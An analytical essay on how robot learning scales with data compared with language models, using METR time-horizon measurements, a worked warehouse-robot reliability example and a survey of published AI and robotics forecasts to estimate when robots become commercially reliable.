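Sartor and Thompson's 2024 meta-analysis combines results from 327 papers on robot models and on language models used in robotics. It finds that performance improves as a power law with data, model size and compute, and that it improves faster than in language. If the finding of faster improvement held up, robotics would need fewer orders of magnitude of growth in these inputs than its current success rates suggest.

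Robot exponents may be higher than language exponents because of how performance is measured. The papers measure different things, and a success rate depends on how hard the task is. In the peg experiment, changing the clearance by 6 mm changed the exponent almost fourfold, with the same robot and learning method. An average over many such tasks partly reflects which ones researchers chose. Language exponents usually describe loss, and their value changes about threefold depending on whether the fitted curve includes a floor, a level below which loss cannot fall.

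Publication bias probably inflates the estimate as well, because a team that trains a larger model and finds no benefit is less likely to publish. Suppose model size makes no difference, and every team compares a small and a large model with 50 trials each at a true success rate of 50%. If only the teams whose larger model came out ahead publish, their papers will show an average gain of about 8 percentage points. Real gains would add to this, but a meta-analysis can't easily separate them from the bias.

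Controlled studies by several independent teams also find that robots improve with more varied data, so the general trend is well supported. The comparison with language needs better evidence, from a study that fits the same formula to the same kind of measure in both fields and runs enough robot trials to estimate failure rates accurately at every scale.

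## What uneven scaling means for AI forecasts

To forecast when its robot will be good enough to sell, a robotics laboratory that knows its scaling exponent must also assume how fast its data will grow, how far the scaling curve will hold, how well lower prediction error translates into finished tasks, and how often a customer will tolerate a failure. A mistake in any one of these assumptions can shift the forecast by years.

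### From a curve to a date

Suppose that a robot's failure rate F falls as a power law in its training data D, so that $F \propto D^{-\alpha}$. Cutting the rate from F₀ to F₁ then takes $(F_0/F_1)^{1/\alpha}$ times the data. If the data double every τ years, the wait is

$$T = \frac{\tau}{\alpha}\,\log_2\frac{F_0}{F_1}.$$

Take a hypothetical warehouse robot that fumbles 20% of the items it packs, and a buyer who will accept 1%. The failure rate has to fall by a factor of 20. With an exponent of 0.5, this takes 400 times the data, and with an exponent of 0.3 it takes about 21,700 times. If the data double every six months, the buyer waits 4.3 years in one case and 7.2 in the other. Other targets give other dates:

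| Failure rate wanted | Data needed, exponent 0.5 | Wait | Data needed, exponent 0.3 | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 16 times | 2.0 years | 100 times | 3.3 years |
| 1% | 400 times | 4.3 years | 21,700 times | 7.2 years |
| 0.1% | 40,000 times | 7.6 years | 47 million times | 12.7 years |

The two exponents are invented, but measured ones vary even more. In the simulated peg-in-hole experiments, the exponent for the failure rate ranged from 0.72 for a loose fit to 0.19 for a tight one. With those exponents, reaching a 1% failure rate would take between 3 and 11 years.

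The growth rate of the data matters as much as the exponent, because doubling either one halves the wait. If the data doubled every year instead of every six months, both waits would double. There is a precedent for six months. Potter cites an Epoch AI finding that training sets for language models have doubled about that often since the early 2010s, and Generalist's collection of wearable-device recordings recently grew at a similar pace. But language developers drew on text that already existed. If the warehouse laboratory starts with 10,000 hours, it needs 4 million hours at the better exponent and 217 million at the worse one. At the worse exponent, the last doubling alone would add about 109 million hours in six months, which is full-time work for about 109,000 people.

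The formula also assumes that the curve never flattens. Suppose that worn grippers and crushed boxes cause failures on 0.5% of items, no matter what the robot has learned. The other failures then have to fall from 19.5% to 0.5%, a factor of 39, and the waits grow to 5.3 and 8.8 years. If worn grippers and crushed boxes caused failures on 1% of items, the robot would never quite reach the target. A laboratory whose robot still fails 20% of the time can hardly tell these cases apart.

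Most laboratories measure prediction error more often than failures, so they need another curve that relates prediction error to failure rate. The failure rate can stay flat through a long decline in prediction error. For example, RoboJEPA's smaller world models predicted steadily better as they grew, but none of them could push an object to a target.

How reliable a robot has to be depends on whether a worker is there to fix its failures. If a robot packs 60 items an hour and a worker needs three minutes to fix each failure, a 20% failure rate takes up 36 minutes of the worker's hour. At 5%, one worker can look after six robots, and at 1%, about 33. A warehouse with high wages might therefore buy robots at 5%, years before they reach 1%, and those first robots would collect data while they worked. A robot alone in a kitchen with glasses and knives has nobody to fix its failures, so even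 a 1% failure rate may be too high.

### Time horizons

Forecasters of software progress usually skip most of this chain. They measure an ability directly, plot it against release dates and extend the line. The measure they use most is the time horizon, the length of task that an AI completes half the time, where length means how long a skilled person would take. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how the organisation obtains it. METR pays professionals to do a large set of software, machine-learning and cybersecurity tasks, times them, and has AI agents attempt the same tasks. It then fits a curve to the agents' success rates,

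$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta\log_2(h/t)}},$$

where t is the human time for a task, h is the agent's time horizon and β is the steepness. The horizon describes how difficult a task the agent can manage. It is not the time the agent spends working, which is usually several times shorter.

In March 2025 the longest horizon was about an hour. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that horizons on METR's tasks, which are mostly software, were doubling about every 3.6 months, or tenfold a year. On a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers, public models had horizons of up to 27 hours.

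To find out whether other kinds of work follow the same trend, METR had compared existing benchmarks in July 2025. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) estimated human times for each benchmark, often roughly, and fitted the same kind of curve to published scores:

| Domain | Time horizon in 2025 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Software, contest mathematics, science questions | 50 to over 200 minutes | 2–6 months |
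| Operating a computer through its screen or web pages | 40 to 100 times shorter | Similar |
| Driving with Tesla's driver-assistance system | Measured differently | About 20 months |
| Answering questions about videos | Not meaningful | Not meaningful |

The computer-use result is the most encouraging for robotics. Those tasks depend on seeing and pointing, and the agents' performance on them was about two years behind their performance on written problems but still improving just as quickly. In one of the two benchmarks, more than three-quarters of a sample of failures involved a click in the wrong place, often after a sensible plan. That resembles a robot that selects the right cup but misses the handle. However, a wrong click does no damage, and a developer can run thousands of copies of a desktop at once.

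Driving is the only domain in the comparison that involves real machines, and its horizon grew much more slowly, at 0.6 doublings a year. That is one doubling about every 20 months, or roughly 1.5-fold growth a year. The data came from volunteers' records of how far Tesla cars went before the driver took over, which METR converted into driving time. Drivers choose when to switch the system on and when to intervene, so the records are an imperfect measure of the system's ability. METR also suspected that Waymo was far ahead of Tesla but could not find usable figures for it. The estimate therefore covers only one company's product up to 2025, and it would be a mistake to apply its doubling time to physical work in general.

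The measure itself can fail on questions about videos. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 82% of questions correctly on clips under two minutes and 67% on videos of half an hour to an hour. Extending that decline gives a horizon of more than 1,000 minutes. That figure means little, because a longer video doesn't necessarily need more steps of reasoning. When METR counted only the parts of a video that mattered to the question, length still hardly affected accuracy.

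### What a horizon leaves out

A 50% success rate is of little use to most employers. METR found an average slope (β) of about 0.6 on its own tasks. At that slope, the 80% horizon is about a fifth of the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon is about a two-hundredth. A model with a 50% horizon of 27 hours would reach 99% only on tasks of about eight minutes. METR does not publish 99% horizons, because measuring them would take many more very short tasks and a few faulty tasks could spoil the result. The eight-minute figure is therefore an extrapolation of the curve, but it gives a rough idea of the gap between 50% and 99% reliability.

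At a doubling time of 3.6 months, the 200-fold growth needed to go from 50% to 99% reliability takes 2.3 years. For driving, METR assumed that the cars fail at a constant rate per hour, which makes the 99% horizon 69 times shorter than the 50% horizon. At 0.6 doublings a year, the cars would need ten years to do at 99% reliability what they now do at 50%. Fields with slow growth take much longer to become more reliable, and failures are more likely to do damage in physical jobs.

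The average also doesn't show which tasks fail. In METR's tests on tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, GPT-5, which has a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded on about a third of the tasks, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. An employer who learns which tasks the model always completes can use it reliably for those long before its average looks good enough. A robot maker can do something similar by choosing its customers, as Waymo does by choosing its cities.

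Equal proportional increases in the time horizon may not be equally hard, either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, refitted the data from 228 tasks and 26 AIs without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Tasks that take humans 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for AIs than tasks that take 2 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

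Errors in the human times affect the trend less than they affect the horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis, while a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3. That factor equals about four months of progress in software, which forecasters can almost ignore, but two years at the driving rate.

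Work inside companies is messier than any of these tests. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared extrapolated horizons with data that OpenAI and Google published on their own use of AI. For September 2026, the extrapolation gave a horizon of 26.7 hours at 80% success. That is 133 times OpenAI's figure for real internal work and 177 times Google's, which implies real horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google.

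Some of that gap comes from the extrapolation, which Naam based on a general capability index. METR's November figure was up to 27 hours at 50% success, which converts to about 5 hours at 80% using the average slope. That would still be roughly 27 times OpenAI's 12 minutes. Some of the internal tasks may have been impossible, an objection Naam discusses, and Anthropic has published too little for a comparison. Even so, benchmark trends don't yet describe ordinary work in software, where the benchmarks come from, which is a reason for caution in applying them to robots.

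The November update also covered work that needs judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of them useful. Models were also worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. METR found improvement on hard-to-score tasks too, but models are clearly stronger at work that can be checked.

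### What carries over to physical work

The 3.6-month doubling time does not carry over to robotics, because it describes tasks that a computer can reset, repeat and grade, and reinforcement learning works unusually well on those. A more useful finding for robotics is that METR saw no domain in which progress was clearly slower than exponential, which suggests that a field that starts late need not stagnate. But METR also warned that benchmarks tend to cover fields where researchers already expect progress, and that it had almost no data on domains with very short horizons. The one robot benchmark it lists, RLBench, consists of simulated tasks, and METR would still like task-by-task results for it.

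A time horizon may not make sense for robots, because it works only if tasks that take people longer are also harder for the machine. Threading a needle takes a person a few seconds and walking round a warehouse takes an hour, but the walk may well be easier for a robot. A long household job is also often a series of short ones, and METR would count handling a thousand separate shirts as one short task done a thousand times. Epoch AI's *where is my ten minute agi* notes a similar mismatch in digital work. AI systems could quickly find information in texts that people would need days to read, but scored only a little over 40% on computer tasks that took people a median of under two minutes. For physical work, the number of failures per thousand attempts in unfamiliar places would probably be more informative than task length.

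### Later on the same path

People hold four views of how robots will improve, and each amounts to a claim about a different part of the formula for the wait.

In *The End of Robot Learning and The Last Research Agenda*, the robot-learning researcher Kyle Vedder (2026) expects robotics to follow the path of language models, with a delay. Language developers began by training on whatever text they could scrape, then chose and bought better examples, and since 2024 have relied increasingly on reinforcement learning. Vedder places robotics between the first two stages. Roboticists already know that scale matters and roughly which methods to use, so they can skip much of the trial and error, but they lack a huge stock of free recordings comparable to the text that language developers scraped.

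Vedder argues that imitation alone will not make robots reliable, just as it did not make chatbots reliable. A common remedy is to let the robot try a task, have a person correct its mistakes, and train on the corrections. This helps, but it is impractical to do for every new task. Vedder instead proposes reconstructing a real scene in a conventional physics simulator, letting the robot practise there with reinforcement learning, and then returning it to the real scene. If this works, robots will get most of what made it so easy for AI to practise coding, including instant resets and harmless failures.

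The best support for this view is that much of the sequence has already happened. Robot models show smooth error curves, earlier training makes new tasks easier to learn, and simulated practice has worked for walking. The view is weakest on the last step, practice at handling objects, because that is what simulators do worst.

### Slower because someone has to collect the data

A second group expects a long lag, because robot data grow only as fast as people and machines can record them. Yearly gains in AI coding speed don't shorten the time it takes to demonstrate folding a shirt. A rich industry could pay for a lot of parallel recording, but it can't keep doubling its data every six months once it employs a noticeable share of the workforce. After that, τ in the formula rises and the remaining doublings take much longer.

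This view fits the past better than it fits the distant future. Robots have lagged, and the largest collections of robot data are recent. But the data shortage is worst before robots are useful enough to record data while they work. The argument is therefore strongest for the years before the first large fleets, and it depends on how much unreliability buyers will accept in a robot.

### Going round the data

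Amelia Michael (2026), in a newsletter essay, argues that the most capable general-purpose AI models could take robotics off its present path altogether. So far, new releases from the leading AI companies have made little difference to robots, for two reasons. Robot policies often contain a vision-language model that reads the instruction and recognises the objects, but it is usually small, with 3 billion parameters in Physical Intelligence's π0 and 7 billion in Figure's Helix. And once that model can tell a mug from a bowl, a better one doesn't improve the arm's movements.

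Michael suggests several ways this could change. A frontier model might control the robot directly. More likely, it would make the decisions and leave fast movements to smaller models, because a humanoid has to adjust its joints hundreds or thousands of times a second to stay upright. It might also write simulators realistic enough for a policy to transfer without further robot data, infer the missing movements and forces from existing video, or invent a better training method.

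Any of these would invalidate a forecast based on today's curve. If better simulation or newly usable video multiplied the useful data by 100 overnight, the warehouse laboratory would skip 6.6 doublings and save 3.3 years at either exponent. A training method that raised the exponent from 0.3 to 0.5 would save 2.9 years. A curve fitted to the old method would not show either improvement in advance. Something similar happened in language models in 2026, when OpenAI's pretraining loss began to fall several times faster.

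Michael is cautious about how likely a bypass is. Coding agents are useful but have not dramatically sped up robotics, which Michael takes as evidence that robots may need information nobody has recorded. Michael also allows that ordinary scaling could produce very capable robots before any bypass arrives.

### Something missing

Brooks thinks the problem lies in the sensors and the hands. Besides the missing sense of touch, he quotes a colleague, Benjie Holson, who says that recordings of robot demonstrations usually lack force at the wrist, fine control of the fingers, and precision better than about 1 to 3 centimetres. Holson guessed the precision figure from published videos.

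The hands are another obstacle. Grippers with two parallel jaws date from the 1960s and still dominate, and according to Brooks no hand with jointed fingers has proved strong and durable enough for real industrial use. Scaling laws for data don't account for such hardware failures. In the warehouse example, Brooks's position is that the error floor is higher than the job allows, so more recordings of the same kind would never be enough. Brooks runs a company that builds wheeled warehouse robots and competes with humanoid makers for investors' money, but the argument doesn't depend on that.

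### Where the four views part

Much of the disagreement depends on whether simulators can model contact accurately. Vedder needs this for reinforcement learning, and it is the most direct of Michael's routes. If simulators can do this, Brooks's objection and the case for a long lag are both much weaker. So far, simulators have handled walking much better than grasping.

AI's progress at programming makes it quite plausible that models will write much better simulators. But reasoning alone can't reveal how slippery a particular worn rubber mat is; a person or robot has to push something across it. A good simulator might need only a few such pushes for calibration, whereas imitation needs hundreds of demonstrations. That would greatly reduce the need for real data without eliminating it.

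Newer models have also complicated Michael's observation that frontier releases do little for robotics. Vedder reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could control robots on basic tasks without special training, a clear step beyond earlier models. The *Teach and Grow* system used the same model to direct a simulated robot almost without error on an easy benchmark. Both results support the idea that general models will take over the higher-level decisions. However, Vedder attributes Astra's ability to pretraining on first-person video of people and on teleoperated robot data. If that is right, the example supports collecting physical data as much as it supports trying to do without it.

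The evidence against Brooks's view on touch comes from tasks that robots can learn mostly from camera data. After training on recordings from handheld grippers, Lin's robots unplugged chargers in unfamiliar places 90% of the time. In the simulated peg experiments, cleaner demonstrations made greater precision possible without any new sensor. Neither tested the skills Brooks has in mind, such as buttoning a shirt or finding a key in a pocket. A fair test would train the same robot with and without touch data at several scales to see whether performance levels off only without touch data. The robot's hand should be sensitive enough to benefit from that data, since inadequate hands are part of Brooks's complaint.

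Over the next few years, a combination of Vedder's path and the data lag looks most likely for tasks that depend on sight and position. Large collections are growing, curves are still falling, and nobody has shown a bypass for contact. For fine work with the fingers, Brooks's argument is stronger so far. The bypass is the hardest outcome to assign a probability to, because it depends on how capable general AI becomes, and forecasters' timelines for that differ by decades.

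### What the published forecasts cover

The forecasts with the nearest dates are for AI that does AI research. The AI Futures Project, which wrote the 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, updated its dates on 10 November 2026. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect a "Superhuman AI Researcher" in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. At that point a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

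The group's earlier model extended METR's time-horizon trend to the point where an AI company would rather lose its human programmers than its AI. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, acknowledge "huge weaknesses" in that method. Nobody knows what horizon corresponds to such an AI, or whether any finite one does, and people disagree strongly about whether the trend should bend upwards. Choosing the failure rate in the warehouse example presents the same difficulty, although the warehouse operator can ask customers.

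Lifland and colleagues' November forecast relies most on METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which estimated that the company was making progress about twice as fast as before. METR would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues converted these estimates into a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI. Three months earlier, the chance of such a speed-up was less than 4% in the most aggressive version of their model.

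They then tried several ways of extending the new figures. Extrapolating the AI models' skill at choosing research directions gave the second half of 2027, Anthropic's own record of how much research it had automated gave late 2027, and staff reports of how much AI helps them gave mid-2028. When they kept only the runs of their full forecasting model that matched the speed-up, the median date was February 2027. The agreement between these estimates is only limited reassurance, because much of the input comes from one company, which redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. When a result was nearly impossible under a forecasting model, the model may be wrong, but it is also more likely that the result was measured incorrectly.

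Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, is more doubtful. *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) reports that he gives about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project puts the chance above 50%. They disagree about whether better AI can keep improving AI research with a fixed supply of computing power and outside data. Kokotajlo expects weaknesses such as the need for huge amounts of data to disappear quickly as research speeds up. This is the most general form of Michael's bypass. If Kokotajlo is right, forecasts based on today's robot curves predict far too little progress. Erdil thinks there isn't enough evidence for such a long feedback loop, and his median forecast for full automation is 2040.

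The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who moderated that discussion, takes a position between the two. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) defends expecting superintelligence by 2030, after arguing for a year and a half that models' weakness at learning on the job limits their usefulness.

The Forecasting Research Institute got much later dates in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, published in June 2026 and based on a poll in April and May. The institute asked respondents when AI would outperform professionals at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, assuming this happens within the century.

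| Forecaster | Milestone | Date or probability | Physical work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues | AI that replaces the best human AI researchers | Likely in 2027 | Not required |
| Lifland and colleagues | AI that can automate all white-collar work | 35–65% before 2028 | Not required |
| Kokotajlo | AI more competent than any human expert | Over 50% before 2029 | Not specified |
| Erdil | AI more competent than any human expert | About 20% before 2029 | Not specified |
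| Erdil | Full automation | Median 2040 | Presumably included |
| Patel | Superintelligence | By 2030 | Not specified |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | AI better than strong professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | Median 2050 | Excluded |
| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | The same | Median 2047 | Excluded |

The difficulty of automating physical work can't explain the spread in these dates, since the latest dates are for a milestone that excludes such work, and Erdil expects full automation a decade sooner. Part of the difference comes from the word "every", which makes the date depend on the last occupation to be automated. The panel also answered before the autumn's results in mathematics and METR's report on Anthropic, which led several other forecasters to revise their dates. Most of the table is little help in predicting when a robot will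 clean a hotel room. That also requires a judgement about how quickly digital research turns into physical skill, and the four views differ on this.

### How earlier forecasts have done

Software forecasts have modestly overestimated progress in some cases and underestimated it in others. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that measurable progress in 2025 ran at about 65% of the pace in their scenario, and later raised the figure to about 75%. At those rates, a year of predicted progress takes 16 to 18 months. Most of the scenario's qualitative predictions were on schedule.

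In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted a time horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year, with 15 and 40 hours as the 20th and 80th percentiles. A model released soon afterwards reached about 12 hours, though that estimate was very uncertain, with a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. In March, Cotra (2026) concluded in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the forecast had been much too conservative. METR's figure of up to 27 hours in November is close to the original median. METR had changed its tasks by then, so the comparison is rough, but the January forecast looks better now than it did in March.

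Predictions about robots are harder to grade because they often include neither a specific task nor a date. In March 2025, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, called the remaining gap in robotics "a few-years-away problem", according to Scientific American. Brooks wrote that September that the first profitable use of humanoid robots with even minimal dexterity was more than ten years off. His claim is specific enough that a single profitable fleet within that time would refute it, while almost nothing that happens before about 2030 could refute Huang's. Brooks also described investors who expected humanoids to take over most human jobs within two years, or by the autumn of 2027.

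Erdil's shorter-term prediction is that by the end of 2027, AI will control robots well enough to do simple physical tasks, such as folding laundry, at roughly human speed. Confirming this would take more than a video of one folded shirt. To show with 95% confidence that a robot fails less than 1% of the time, someone would have to watch it fold about 300 garments without a mistake, preferably in homes that are new to it, which would take five hours at one garment a minute.
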